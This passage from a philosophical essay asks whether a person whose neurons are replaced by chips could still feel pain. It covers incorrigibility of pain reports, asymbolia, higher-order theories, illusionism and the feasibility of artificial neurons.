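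Later work by the same group, which included people with fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread chronic pain), gives some reason for caution about the scans. In *Fibromyalgia pain and its modulation by hypnotic and non-hypnotic suggestion* (2008), Derbyshire, Whalley and Oakley asked whether suggestion, which readily alters pain under hypnosis, works as well without it. In *Suggestions to Reduce Clinical Fibromyalgia Pain and Experimentally Induced Pain* (2016), Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues gave 13 patients suggestions to alter their usual pain and 15 healthy people suggestions to alter the pain of a hot stimulus. The suggestions had parallel effects on perceived pain in the two groups, but different effects on their brains.

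Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues propose that suggestion altered the patients' pain through brain regions related to pain. In the healthy people, they propose, it engaged cognitive control, the processes by which people regulate their own thoughts and responses. A sceptic might suspect that the healthy people changed how they dealt with the heat more than how it felt. The researchers don't draw that conclusion, but similar changes in what people say about their pain can evidently come from different changes in their brains.

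These experiments show at most that a suggestion sometimes produces a pain in hypnotized volunteers. They would support the incorrigibility thesis if they showed that believing one is in pain always produces a pain, because then no such belief would be false. Langland-Hassan considers this defence and replies that "always" is too strong. Sensations often stay the same whatever a person believes. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Beliefs may sometimes change sensations, though psychologists and philosophers disagree about how often.

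### Pain in a missing foot

Many people feel pain in a limb that surgeons have removed. *Bad by Nature* uses such cases to argue against incorrigibility. In its example, Julie says that she has an intense pain in her amputated foot. If pains are bodily episodes, she is hallucinating the pain, because she has no foot for it to be in. She is still suffering, just as someone who hallucinates a tarantula is really afraid.

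Referred pain, in which someone feels pain away from its source, is a milder case. A person with a damaged heart may feel the pain in his arm. On the same theory, he is right that he has a pain but feels it in the wrong place.

It isn't clear that Julie believes anything false. She knows that her foot is gone, so she isn't fooled by how things appear, just as someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines isn't fooled by how they look. She may say that she has a pain in her foot, but she would presumably agree that there is nothing there to be injured. Langland-Hassan uses "pain" for the sensation when he discusses incorrigibility, and Julie certainly has that sensation. *Bad by Nature* accepts that she suffers, so the disagreement is over whether to call what she suffers from a pain. We can ask whether RobotPete's head hurts without settling that question.

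### Blind people who say they can see

Damage to the visual parts of the brain can leave people blind without their realizing it. Patients with this rare but well-documented condition, Anton syndrome, may describe a room they can't see, walk into the furniture, and blame the poor light. The condition affects sight rather than pain, but it suggests that people can be wrong about whether they are having a whole kind of experience.

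On the simplest reading, such a patient has no visual experience but believes she does. She might instead have vivid visual images and take them for sight, as people do when they dream. She would then be right that she was having visual experiences but wrong about their source. Her descriptions of the room would be false in either case, so they don't show which reading is correct.

Chalmers can accept the simplest reading because he thinks these patients, unlike Joe, have impaired reasoning. Block thinks Joe is impaired too, because his introspection is malfunctioning.

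Chalmers needs a way to recognize impairment without first deciding what somebody feels, and Anton syndrome provides one. The patient keeps hitting her shins on a table she says she can see, and keeps making excuses. Anyone can tell that she is handling the evidence badly, whatever her experience is like. Joe, by contrast, describes the basketball game correctly and has no evidence to explain away.

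Someone who agrees with Block can accept all this and reply that a fault in introspection needn't affect anything else. If some patients with Anton syndrome reason well about everything except their sight, then a local fault can cause large mistakes about experience, and Joe's chips may cause one too. Chalmers has a good reason for excluding the patient, but Block can still say that Joe has a fault the same test would miss, so the comparison does little to settle the dispute.

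Something similar could happen with pain. Imagine a woman whose brain damage has ended her headaches, but who still sincerely complains of them. Other people can discover that someone is denying their blindness because sight is supposed to give information about things that others can check, such as where the furniture is. The woman's complaints can't be checked in this way. Her doctors would look for the cause of the pain, fail to find it, and probably conclude that she had a headache they couldn't explain.

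Langland-Hassan makes a related argument from delusions. People with schizophrenia may believe that somebody has put thoughts into their minds, or that aliens are secretly watching them. If people can hold such irrational beliefs, he sees no obvious reason why they couldn't hold irrational beliefs about their own pain. This is a good argument against the strict thesis, but it doesn't affect the claim about people of sound mind, because his examples are of people who are ill.

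### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In pain asymbolia, another rare result of brain damage, people treat painful stimuli as if they didn't matter. Some smile or laugh when a doctor pricks one hand, then hold out the other. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that people with the condition feel pain without its painfulness. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) calls this the standard interpretation and rejects it.

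Some patients with asymbolia say that it hurts. One, described in a 1937 report, told the doctors, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". Berthier and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in 1988. They identified six people with asymbolia who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. The doctors pricked and pinched them, applied heat, squeezed their Achilles tendons, and pretended to be about to punch them. The patients barely flinched, and several were remarkably cheerful.

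The researchers also increased the strength of a stimulus until each person called it painful, and then until the person could no longer stand it. Three patients first called it painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, nearly a third higher than the average of 3.9 for five people without the condition. The gap between the two points was more than 600 per cent greater in the patients. So the patients began calling the stimulus painful at roughly the usual level, but tolerated much stronger stimuli after that.

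Griffith and Kind think the patients' words are poor evidence. In 1928, a doctor pricked a woman's hand and asked whether it had hurt. She said it had, but that she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. The question was leading, and she couldn't say where the pain was. In a report from 1931, two patients remembered the doctors inflicting pain but said they hadn't felt it. Two more, in 1948, insisted that a pinprick didn't hurt even when it drew blood. Many of these patients also have trouble understanding language, so it isn't clear what they mean by "hurts".

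Griffith and Kind also argue, without relying on the reports, that if pain is essentially made up of a sensation and an emotional response, and these patients have only the sensation, then what they have isn't pain. A defender of the standard interpretation can deny that pain has essential parts. Human beings normally have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still a human being. Pain might likewise normally have both parts but sometimes lack one.

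A defender can also say that doctors were wrong to diagnose asymbolia in patients who never call anything painful. The argument also doesn't have to rely on a few rare patients, since people who have had morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it, though the drug may make their reports less reliable. The dispute is partly about whether asymbolia is a specific deficit or one part of a broader syndrome. In *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, Klein and Duval (2023) find the same disagreement in an old split between German and French medicine.

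Whichever side is right, it is hard to find a patient who was mistaken about his own pain. The man who said that it hurt a bit was wrong to say so only if pain has to be unpleasant. Even then, he also said that it didn't bother him, and his whole description may be an accurate account of an odd experience. The patients who bled and said that it didn't hurt may have been right too. *Bad by Nature* offers another description, on which people with asymbolia have pains and even feel that the pains are bad, but don't suffer from them.

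The reverse condition gives critics of incorrigibility a more promising case. Langland-Hassan discusses a patient whom Ploner and colleagues described in 1999. The patient had great difficulty saying where a painful stimulus was or what it was like, but he was clearly uncomfortable and wanted to avoid more of it. If pain requires the usual sensation, he would have been wrong to think he was in pain. But this is only one patient, and he may have had an ordinary pain that he couldn't locate. Even if the sensation was missing, Langland-Hassan finds it natural to say that someone so distressed is in pain.

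Langland-Hassan sees a way to rule out false positives, at least for intense pain. Suppose that the right kind of distress is enough for pain, whatever the sensation, and that a state counts as believing that one is in intense pain only if it causes such distress. Then anyone who believes that he is in intense pain is in pain. Langland-Hassan doesn't think the case for this is conclusive. It would imply that the initiate, a terrified student with something cold on his back, was in pain because he was terrified, but most people would say that he had a nasty fright and that it didn't hurt.

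### What ordinary speakers say

Some of these disputes depend on what "pain" means, and philosophers have tried to settle that by asking the public. In *Hallucinating Pain*, Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma (2013) reject philosophers' reasons for thinking that we know about pain by introspection. In *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020) describe one of their surveys, which is about Jenny, who is taking part in a trial of a new antidepressant. The company suspects the drug of having strange side effects. As Jenny walks down the street after her morning dose, it suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. The researchers asked participants whether she might merely have hallucinated the pain.

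Of those who answered, 64.5 per cent said this was possible, significantly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reuter and colleagues conclude that most English speakers distinguish between seeming to have a pain and having one, contrary to what philosophers generally assume.

It depends on what people took "hallucinated" to mean. They knew that it felt to Jenny as if there was a pain in her ankle. Some may have meant only that nothing was wrong with the ankle and the drug was making it hurt. Philosophers who think pain is a feeling would agree that this could happen. Borg and colleagues have a similar worry about other surveys, which ask whether a pain is "in the mind". People are likely to hear this as asking whether somebody is making it up.

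Borg and colleagues also complain that the samples were often small and that many respondents were students. One pair of studies, on whether two people could feel the same pain, had 35 and 57 respondents. As far as they can tell, the surveys covered only pains like a stubbed toe, although many people live with chronic pain, which may move around the body or have no definite location. Their main objection is that the surveys show at most that people sometimes think of pain as something in the body, and people may think of it as a feeling at other times.

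They wrote eight scenarios of their own. In one, the conjoined twins Adam and Zed kick a rock and scrape the leg they share. Adam says it hurts, and Zed says it doesn't. In another, a skater named Maya falls and badly injures her wrist, but it never hurts. Respondents rated their agreement that Zed and Maya had pain, from 1 ("clearly agree") to 7 ("clearly disagree"). The averages were 5.70 for Zed and 5.79 for Maya, so people tended to think that someone who doesn't feel an injury has no pain from it.

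That is consistent with the answers about Jenny. Someone who thinks a pain must be both an injury and a feeling would deny that Zed and Maya have pains, and would also say Jenny might have hallucinated hers. But Borg and colleagues included scenarios in which people felt pain without injury, and report that all their results favoured the view of pain as a feeling. They describe these as early results from a pilot study.

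The public also seems to think people can have pains they don't notice, which would count against self-intimation. In 2010, Sytsma asked about injured people who become absorbed in something else and later say they weren't aware of any pain at the time. On a scale from 1, "clearly in pain but not feeling it", to 7, "clearly not in pain", the average answer was 3.02. Reuter and Sytsma later found that people tend to regard unfelt pains as quite common.

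These answers are compatible with the ones about Maya if people think a pain can go unfelt for a while but must be felt at some time. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* mentions this as a moderate position. On this view, the woman's headache could have continued unfelt when she forgot it during the film, but Maya's injury would be painless.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of pain contains several ideas that can conflict, and that different stories bring out different ones. If so, the question "Can someone hallucinate a pain?" has no single answer in ordinary English. A survey also can't show whether the initiate's back hurt.

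### Brief mistakes and lasting ones

The table gives the reading of each case that seems most plausible. The last column matters for the weaker claim, which covers only people who are thinking clearly.

| Case | Documented or invented | Most plausible reading | Was the person calm and unimpaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbed tooth | Philosophers' example | Mistaken belief or pain caused by fear | No, frightened |
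| Ice taken for a hot iron | Philosophers' story | Mistaken belief, quickly corrected | No, frightened |
| Pain by suggestion | Documented | Real pain | Under hypnosis |
| Missing foot | Documented | Real pain, but not in the foot | Yes |
| Anton syndrome | Documented | Mistaken belief about sight | No, brain damage |
| Asymbolia | Documented, but rare | Depends on what "pain" means | No, brain damage |

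The ice example is the best case against the strict thesis. It is invented, but it requires nothing strange, and it would be surprising if nobody had ever made such a mistake. A defender can say that the initiate's expectation really did make his back hurt, or that he had no time to form a belief, and either might be true of him. But the thesis allows no exceptions, so the defender needs some such explanation to be true of everyone who has ever mistaken cold, fear or an itch for pain. There is no good reason to believe that, so if "seems" refers to judgement, the thesis is probably false.

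None of these people calmly attends, day after day, to what seems to be a strong pain when there is no pain. Someone like that would threaten the weaker claim. Nobody has found such a person, but this doesn't strongly support the claim, because it isn't clear how anyone could identify one. A doctor who accepts patients' reports of pain, as the IASP advises, will never record a mistake of this kind. Brain scans don't provide an independent check, because researchers learned which activity goes with pain by scanning people who said they were in pain.

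## Pain that exists only as a thought about pain: higher-order theories and illusionism

On David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness, the initiate who mistakes ice for a hot iron is consciously in pain for as long as it seems to him that he is, even though his belief that he is in pain appears to be false. Mandik uses this theory to defend the incorrigibility thesis. If the theory is right, thinking that one is in pain is enough to make one feel pain, whether one thinks with neurons or with chips.

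### How a thought makes a pain conscious

If a woman told us she was in pain but wholly unaware of it, we wouldn't call her pain conscious. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) generalize this to the principle that a conscious mental state is one that a person is appropriately aware of being in. They regard the principle as common sense and offer higher-order theory as an explanation of the awareness.

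For a headache, the explanation goes like this:

1. The woman has a headache, which at this stage is an unconscious state with its own causes and effects.
2. She has the thought that she is in pain. This is a higher-order thought, because it represents her as being in some mental state.
3. The thought makes her aware of herself as being in pain, and so her headache is conscious.
4. The thought itself usually remains unconscious. It would be conscious only if she had a further thought about having it.

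The fourth step prevents a regress, since otherwise every thought would need another to make it conscious. It also helps with the worry that explaining consciousness by awareness is circular. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that being aware of something means representing it, and that people often represent things unconsciously, as when a word flashes past too quickly to notice but still affects what they do next.

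The word "appropriately" means that the awareness has to seem direct to you, as if it didn't rest on inference or observation. If a trusted friend tells you that you are jealous, you may believe her without your jealousy becoming conscious. Likewise, if the footballer concludes from the blood on his sock that his leg must hurt, his belief doesn't qualify. The initiate's thought that his back is burning may qualify, because he isn't aware of reasoning his way to it.

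Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so it isn't obvious why thinking about a pain should make the pain conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the thought has to ascribe a state to the thinker, and nobody can be in a rock state. A person can be in a state of metabolizing bilirubin, but they doubt that our livers can trigger thoughts that seem direct in the required way. This reply helps explain which states can become conscious, but not yet how a thought could turn an unfelt pain into one that hurts.

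Block thinks a pain can be conscious without a thought about it. He imagines two people in pain, only one of whom is introspecting, and counts both as having conscious states because he thinks pains are by nature felt. Rosenthal could agree about these two people, since the one who isn't introspecting may still have an unconscious thought that she is in pain. He and Block would disagree about someone who was in pain but had no such thought.

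### The thought without the pain

The headache and the thought about it are separate states, so it seems that either could occur without the other. Followers of Rosenthal disagree about what happens when the thought occurs alone. A conscious pain requires both states on the relational reading of the theory, but only the thought on the non-relational reading.

| Is there a pain? | Is there a thought that one is in pain? | Non-relational reading | Relational reading |
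|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | conscious pain | conscious pain |
| yes | no | unconscious pain | unconscious pain |
| no | yes | conscious pain, but only "notional" | no pain |
| no | no | no pain | no pain |

A notional pain exists only in the sense that somebody has a thought about it. Mandik reports that Rosenthal favours the non-relational reading, on which anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain, at least notionally. The incorrigibility thesis is true on this reading, but Mandik acknowledges that it is false on the relational reading, because a person can have the thought when there is no pain.

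Suppose that a patient thinks on Monday that her head is throbbing, and it is. On Tuesday she has the same thought, but her head only itches. On Wednesday she has the thought again, with neither a headache nor an itch. Weisberg and Rosenthal discuss a parallel case in which somebody thinks that she is seeing red when she is seeing red, when she is seeing green, and when she is seeing nothing. They argue that it is like seeing red for her each time, because what her experience is like depends on how she is aware of it. By the same reasoning, the patient's experience is like having a throbbing headache on all three days, and it is equally bad each time.

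One could say instead that the patient's experience depends on the lower-order state and not on her thought about it, so that she feels an itch on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday. But Lau and Brown point out in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations* that this view in a sense rejects the higher-order approach.

Several philosophers nevertheless hold that conscious pain requires both the pain and the thought about it. Jonah Wilberg, to whom Berger replies in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, holds that consciousness is a property of particular mental states. On Wednesday the patient has no headache that could have this property, so Wilberg can say that she has no conscious headache. Uriah Kriegel reaches a similar result by treating the awareness and the rest of the experience as parts of one complex state, so that the patient has no conscious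 pain if either part is missing.

Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Wednesday the patient is still aware of herself as being in pain. If this awareness explains why Monday's headache feels like something to her, it is hard to see why it would not do the same on Wednesday. Kriegel needs to say what the missing part contributes. The most natural answer is the hurting, but then the awareness no longer explains why a headache hurts.

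Another suggestion is that Wednesday's case never happens, perhaps because the brain can't produce the thought without feedback from a real pain, or can't produce it if the mismatch is too great. This might be true of human brains, and if so, it would be a good reason to trust patients. But Weisberg and Rosenthal concede that it doesn't explain what makes Monday's experience the way it is. A sceptic could also doubt that the thought would still depend on a real pain after the surgery, since a chip would send the same feedback with or without one.

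### Can a pain that does not exist hurt?

In *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011), Block argues that cases like Wednesday's are fatal to the approach. The journal *Analysis* published the paper with replies by Rosenthal and Weisberg and a response from Block. According to *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar on the paper, Block distinguishes modest theories from ambitious ones and objects to the ambitious ones. A modest theory explains only the sense in which a state is conscious if one is aware of being in it. An ambitious theory also tries to explain what it is like to be in the state.

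Applied to the patient, the objection is:

1. A conscious state is a state that one is aware of being in.
2. On Wednesday, the state that the patient is aware of being in is a headache.
3. The headache doesn't exist, and a state has to exist to be conscious, so she is not in a conscious state.
4. But for her it is exactly like having a conscious headache, so she is in a conscious state.

The last two steps contradict each other. A less technical worry is that we care about headaches because they hurt, and it is hard to see how a headache that doesn't exist could hurt anyone or give them a reason to take an aspirin.

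Rosenthal denies that the state has to exist. In his reply to Block, which Mandik quotes, he says that all that matters for a state's being conscious is that one seems to oneself to be in it, and the content of the thought determines whether one does. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare the patient with Macbeth, who is in some sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger. The patient is aware of a headache in the same sense, and they conclude that one can be in a conscious state that does not exist. They add that her thought isn't wholly empty, because it is about her, and she exists.

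The comparison with Macbeth helps to answer the logical objection, since people do talk about being aware of things that aren't there. It is less help in showing that a nonexistent pain would hurt. An imaginary dagger can't cut anybody, and an imaginary headache might be just as harmless. But Macbeth's alarm is real, and bad for him whether or not there is a dagger. Rosenthal needs the hurting to be like the alarm, which requires only that things appear a certain way, whereas Block thinks the hurting is a feature of the pain itself.

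Weisberg (2011) accepts the charge that he is abusing Block's notion of "what-it's-like-ness" and says he will go on doing so, because the higher-order approach accounts for the sense of the phrase that matters in a theory of consciousness. Weisberg and Rosenthal later defend that sense by appealing to Thomas Nagel, who wrote that a conscious organism is one for which there is something it is like to be that organism. They argue that if someone were in no way aware of a state, there would be nothing it was like *for* her.

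That is plausible, but it makes awareness necessary for a felt pain, and Wednesday's case requires it to be sufficient. One could agree that a pain nobody is aware of doesn't hurt, and still think that being aware of a pain hurts only when the pain exists. Weisberg and Rosenthal think their reading is the best interpretation of Nagel's phrase, but they don't claim that it follows from the phrase, and Block can reasonably prefer another.

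In *phenomenally hot*, the blogger replies instead that there is something it is like to have the thought itself. The patient is therefore in a state that exists and feels to her like a headache, and her pains matter because of this feeling. He reports an objection based on Rosenthal's comparison with an umpire, who makes a runner out by calling him out but is not himself out. Similarly, a thought can make a pain conscious without becoming conscious itself. The blogger agrees, but says the comparison concerns only whether one is aware of being in a state. He considers what it is like to be in the state a separate question, and thinks only the thought could be the state that it is like something to be in.

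Richard Brown has developed a theory of the same kind, on which the higher-order state itself has the felt character. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that there would then never be anything it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. This result is odd, but it means that the patient's complaint on Wednesday is about something real. Berger also avoids giving the missing headache a property, because he holds that consciousness is a property of the person, who appears to herself to be in pain, and not of her states.

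Weisberg and Rosenthal believe experiments support their view. Some studies of change blindness have found evidence that people's visual systems register an object's new appearance while the people still seem to be aware of the old one. If so, people can be in one state while being aware of themselves as being in another, and Weisberg and Rosenthal regard a thought about a state that doesn't exist as a special case of this mismatch.

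The evidence is about vision, and a person who misses a change is still looking at something. This is far from showing that someone could have a headache with no underlying state. Even the people who felt pain under hypnosis aren't a clear example, because their brain activity might be the underlying state.

### Notional pain and RobotPete

Mandik asked about consciously felt pain, but when he defends the incorrigibility thesis, he says that someone with the right thought is in pain "at least in a notional sense". Whether this answers his question depends on what a notional pain is like.

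If a notional pain is no more painful than Macbeth's imagined dagger is sharp, a sceptic can agree that robots could have notional pains, meaning only that a robot might think it was in pain and be wrong. But if Rosenthal is right that notional and ordinary pains are alike for the person who has them, then a notional pain is the kind of pain Mandik was asking about. It would be called "notional" because a state was missing from the patient's head, but it would be no easier for her to bear.

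Suppose, as a concession to the sceptic, that a headache requires neurons but a thought does not. After the last operation, RobotPete thinks his head is throbbing but has no headache. He is permanently in the condition the patient was in on Wednesday. The non-relational reading implies that he suffers exactly as he did before the surgery, while the relational reading implies that he feels no pain and is wrong whenever he thinks he does.

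If the headache is a matter of functional organization, the chips preserve both the headache and the thought, and RobotPete is consciously in pain on both readings. Mandik therefore needs notional pains only against someone who believes that chips can support the thought but not the pain. That person is unlikely to accept a theory on which the thought is enough for conscious pain, because she already believes that RobotPete has the thought and feels nothing.

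The weaker claim that people of sound mind are usually right about what they feel doesn't settle the matter either. On the relational reading, it could be true of everyone with a natural brain but false of RobotPete.

The non-relational reading also implies that a robot unlike RobotPete, with nothing resembling an injury or a damage detector, would be in agony if it had the right thought about itself. A defender could reply that such a thought may be difficult for a robot to have, since the robot would have to understand what pain is and form the thought without apparent inference. Even so, some readers will conclude that the theory wrongly equates a belief about agony with agony.

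Mandik rightly admits that this defence of the incorrigibility thesis falls far short of showing that the argument for robot pain is sound. Even if Rosenthal can answer Block's objection, the sceptic can still reject Rosenthal's theory, and nothing about the surgery gives her a reason to change her mind.

### Pain as an illusion

Rosenthal allows that a patient can be wrong about which states she is in, but not about what they are like for her. Illusionists think she is wrong about that too. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, claims that experiences have no felt qualities and that introspection misrepresents them as having some. He notes that some higher-order theories might be reformulated in illusionist terms.

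Frankish introduces illusionism by analogy with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things with one's mind. If someone seemed to have this power, we could accept it as real and revise physics, accept it as real and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it is a trick and investigate how the performer does it. Frankish recommends the third approach to the felt qualities of experience, which he calls phenomenal properties. He calls the task of explaining why we seem to have them the illusion problem.

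According to illusionists, a headache involves a physical property of the brain, perhaps a very complicated one, that regularly causes introspection to represent a simple, awful, inner feel. Frankish would call this a quasi-phenomenal property. It has no felt quality itself. Our introspective representations can't have real felt qualities either, since the illusion would then contain what illusionists deny, so illusionists have to explain these representations in broadly functional terms.

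An illusionist can still accept that people are sometimes in pain. Frankish describes Georges Rey's distinction between a weak and a strong concept of pain. The weak concept is functional, and is linked to sensory information about a pain's intensity and apparent location and to how other people behave when they are hurt. When we reflect on such cases, we develop the strong concept of pain as a special quality that we are directly aware of and that causes the behaviour. An illusionist can say that the patient with the headache is in pain in the weak sense, but that nobody has ever been in pain in the strong sense.

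RobotPete is then in the same position as everyone else. His chips respond to one another as his neurons did, so he still has pain in the weak sense. He lacks the special quality that the strong concept describes, but NaturalPete lacked it too. So although an illusionist denies that seeming to have a felt quality entails having one, they have no reason to think the operations took anything away.

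Another of Frankish's examples, from Nicholas Humphrey, illustrates this. The psychologist Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that, from a particular angle, looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Humphrey thinks that brain states likewise create an illusion when we introspect on them. A copy of Gregory's object with the same shape but made of a different material would also look like an impossible triangle from that angle, and neither would be a real one.

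RobotPete's introspective mechanisms receive the same signals from a chip as they would have received from a cell, so they produce the same representations. Illusionists disagree about which properties of a sensory state introspection responds to, and some may think it responds partly to the neural material that carries the information, which the chips change. But an illusionist could deny that the representations are the same only by denying that chips can represent anything, which would be a claim about thought rather than felt qualities.

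Illusionism also makes Joe's case less puzzling. For an illusionist, his headache never had a feel that the operations could remove, and they preserve everything that originally led him to call it an 8.

### Dennett's robot

Frankish names Daniel Dennett as the leading defender of illusionism. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), Dennett imagines trying to prove a sceptic wrong by writing a pain program or designing a robot that feels pain. He expects the complications to be instructive, including one about the ordinary concept of pain.

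According to Dennett, our ordinary concept of pain requires that pain be awful and that people can't be wrong about having it. But some patients on morphine say that they are still in pain and no longer mind. Either they are right, and their pain isn't awful, or they are wrong about being in pain. Dennett concludes that nothing could have both properties in every case, so the ordinary concept is incoherent and neither a robot nor a human being could satisfy it.

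The title of Dennett's paper is therefore misleading on its own. He thought a robot could in principle embody a good scientific theory of pain, once someone had developed one. He was blunter in later work, writing in a passage quoted in Internet Infidels' *sentience not explained* that a suitably programmed robot with a silicon brain would be conscious.

Dennett's argument requires both infallibility and awfulness to be essential to pain, so one could respond by giving up either. Giving up infallibility seems sensible, since somebody has very likely mistaken cold or fear for pain, but it means giving up the incorrigibility thesis when "seems" refers to judgement. Giving up awfulness is compatible with the thesis, but then proving that RobotPete was in pain would not show that anything was bad for him, which is presumably the reason most people want to know whether he was in pain.

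### The reply that a seeming pain hurts

Many philosophers think pain is the hardest case for illusionism. If a conjuror seems to bend a spoon with his mind, he may have bent it earlier. But if a patient seems to have a throbbing headache, they say, her head already hurts, so the pain can't be merely apparent. This is close to Kripke's point that whatever feels like pain is pain.

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes how dismissive critics of illusionism can be. Katalin Balog finds the view extraordinarily implausible because it conflicts with our awareness of our own minds, and she prefers to explain how anyone could be tempted by it. Martine Nida-Rümelin thinks an illusionist doesn't succeed in denying that conscious experience exists, but "is under the illusion of denying it".

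If "seems" in the reply means that the patient has an experience with the felt quality of pain, then seeming to be in pain does entail being in pain, but an illusionist has not agreed that she seems to be in pain in that sense. The illusionist has agreed only that her brain represents her as having such an experience and that she therefore judges that she is having one. Anyone who insists that this representation must itself hurt is assuming that illusionism is false.

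Frankish still has to explain why his view is so hard to believe. He reports Derk Pereboom's suggestion that we can check what we see by moving around or using a ruler, but have no similar way to check introspection. Weisberg and Rosenthal make much the same point in defence of notional pains. François Kammerer, another illusionist, tries to explain why the view strikes us as absurd and not merely false. He suggests that we naturally understand any illusion as an experience that fails to match the world. On that understanding, an illusion of pain would have to include an experience of pain, so we can't make sense of having the illusion without the experience.

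These explanations show that illusionism could be true even though we find it incredible. They aren't evidence that it is true, because we would also find it incredible if it were false. Diamantis uses the term "hyper-illusion" for cases where how things seem to seem differs from how they actually seem, and proposes an account of pain's unpleasantness along these lines. The idea is at least intelligible, but someone in severe pain who is told that it only seems to seem unpleasant is unlikely to think she has learned anything about her pain.

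Niikawa argues that the disagreement is fundamentally about words. In one ordinary sense, calling his headache conscious just means that having it makes him feel some way, and he thinks nobody could reasonably doubt that it does. Illusionists use "phenomenal consciousness" in a more demanding sense, and it is reasonable to doubt that consciousness in that sense exists. If he is right, illusionists can admit that headaches hurt, as long as this doesn't commit them to any special inner quality. They shouldn't expect accepting illusionism to relieve a headache, since Frankish says that believing the theory leaves our introspective representations unchanged.

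The realist has the stronger argument here if she claims only that a headache that feels bad is bad. But that claim is about felt seeming, so she can apply it to RobotPete only if she already knows that his head feels bad to him. An illusionist who worries about NaturalPete's headache doesn't face this problem, because whatever worries him is still present after surgeons replace Pete's neurons with prosthetic ones.

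## Artificial neurons and the proposal to test consciousness by implanting chips

Every argument about RobotPete assumes that a chip could do a neuron's work. Engineers have been building electronic circuits that fire like neurons since the early 1990s, but Pete's chips would also have to exchange the right signals with their many neighbours and change as he learns.

### What devices have matched

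In an experiment on squid, electronics did one small part of this job. When a neuron fires, a brief spike in voltage travels to the end of the cell and makes it release chemicals onto the next one. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe the experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* Experimenters recorded a spike at the squid's giant synapse, where one very large nerve cell passes signals to another, then used an amplifier to force the same voltage on the end of the first cell. The second cell's response was "virtually indistinguishable" from its response to the natural spike.

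This supports Mandik's assumption that a neuron responds to the signals it receives, whatever produced them. But the first cell was still in place and released the chemicals itself. The amplifier only repeated a recording and could not calculate when the cell should fire next.

Other devices do more but match biological neurons less closely. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider mentions an artificial hippocampus that Ted Berger's laboratory created for people who can't form new memories. Such a device could help its users without matching any of the cells they have lost, just as a cochlear implant lets a deaf person hear without copying the cells of the inner ear. Schneider and Mandik also report that the OpenWorm project uploaded a worm, *C. elegans*, to a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm. But the worm has only 302 neurons,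 and the robot could behave like it while working very differently inside. The robot's circuits also never had to work with living cells.

Finding out what each chip should do is harder than making it fast enough. According to Schneider and Mandik, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which makes them some ten million times slower than a microprocessor. But Pete's surgeons would need to know about every neuron in his brain. In 2022, Gidon and colleagues reported that the largest electrode array for recording neurons had 65,536 channels, which is fewer than one for every million neurons in a human brain.

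### What else a neuron does

Better engineering might solve these problems, but Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016) and Rosa Cao (2022) raised a deeper one. Neurons don't work only by passing signals across synapses. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes and affects nearby cells without a synapse. Neurons also consume oxygen and glucose, and their activity creates electric fields that can slightly influence other neurons. A chip that copied only the spikes would leave all of this out.

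Schneider and Mandik also point out that carbon forms stronger and more stable bonds than silicon and many more compounds, which is why astrobiologists expect life elsewhere to be based on carbon. If the difference matters this much to life, they say, we shouldn't rule out that it matters to consciousness too. This is only a reason to leave the question open, which is how they present it. Silicon may be a poor material for building an organism from scratch, but Pete's surgeons only have to fit it into an existing one.

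Chalmers can add to the list of things a chip must do. He already allows that glial cells, which support neurons, may matter. If they do, he says, they are among the components of the brain's organization and the surgeons must replace them too. By the same reasoning, if nitric oxide affects what other cells do at the level of detail he has chosen, a replacement must release the gas at the right moments.

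Chalmers considers the possibility that no silicon device could meet this standard because what a neuron does is uncomputable. He sees little evidence for this, but says it would not affect his principle of organizational invariance, which covers only functional isomorphs. If a silicon isomorph is impossible, the principle still holds but has no implications for silicon. He adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, perhaps neurons and artificial cells built from slightly different molecules. It would be arbitrary to accept the principle for those systems but for no others.

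This reply protects Chalmers but does not help Mandik, whose argument requires the operations to produce an actual robot. If no chip can do a neuron's work, his claim about what surgeons can do is false, and there is no RobotPete for the incorrigibility thesis to apply to. He could still say that robot pain involves no contradiction, but a sceptic can accept that.

Mandik could ask for better prosthetic neurons, with a supply of glucose and a way of making nitric oxide. The more of these features he adds, the more the prosthetic neurons resemble artificial living cells. A patient with a brain made of such cells might count as a robot in his loose sense, but her pain would be consistent with the view that pain requires living tissue.

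He could instead use chips that only roughly match neurons. Neurons die and change their connections throughout life, and having a headache doesn't require them all to stay exactly the same. So a rough copy of a brain might feel pain too. But the arguments from fading and dancing qualia are about isomorphs, and don't establish how rough a copy can be before the pain changes.

### Chemistry that makes no difference to function

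Block's objection would apply even to a perfect chip. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* summarizes his 2025 paper on the subject. Block distinguishes the computational processes in a brain, which fill certain causal roles, from the "subcomputational" processes that implement them. In Pete's case, a cell and its replacement chip fill the same role, but the cell does so through chemistry. Block thinks theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the chemistry.

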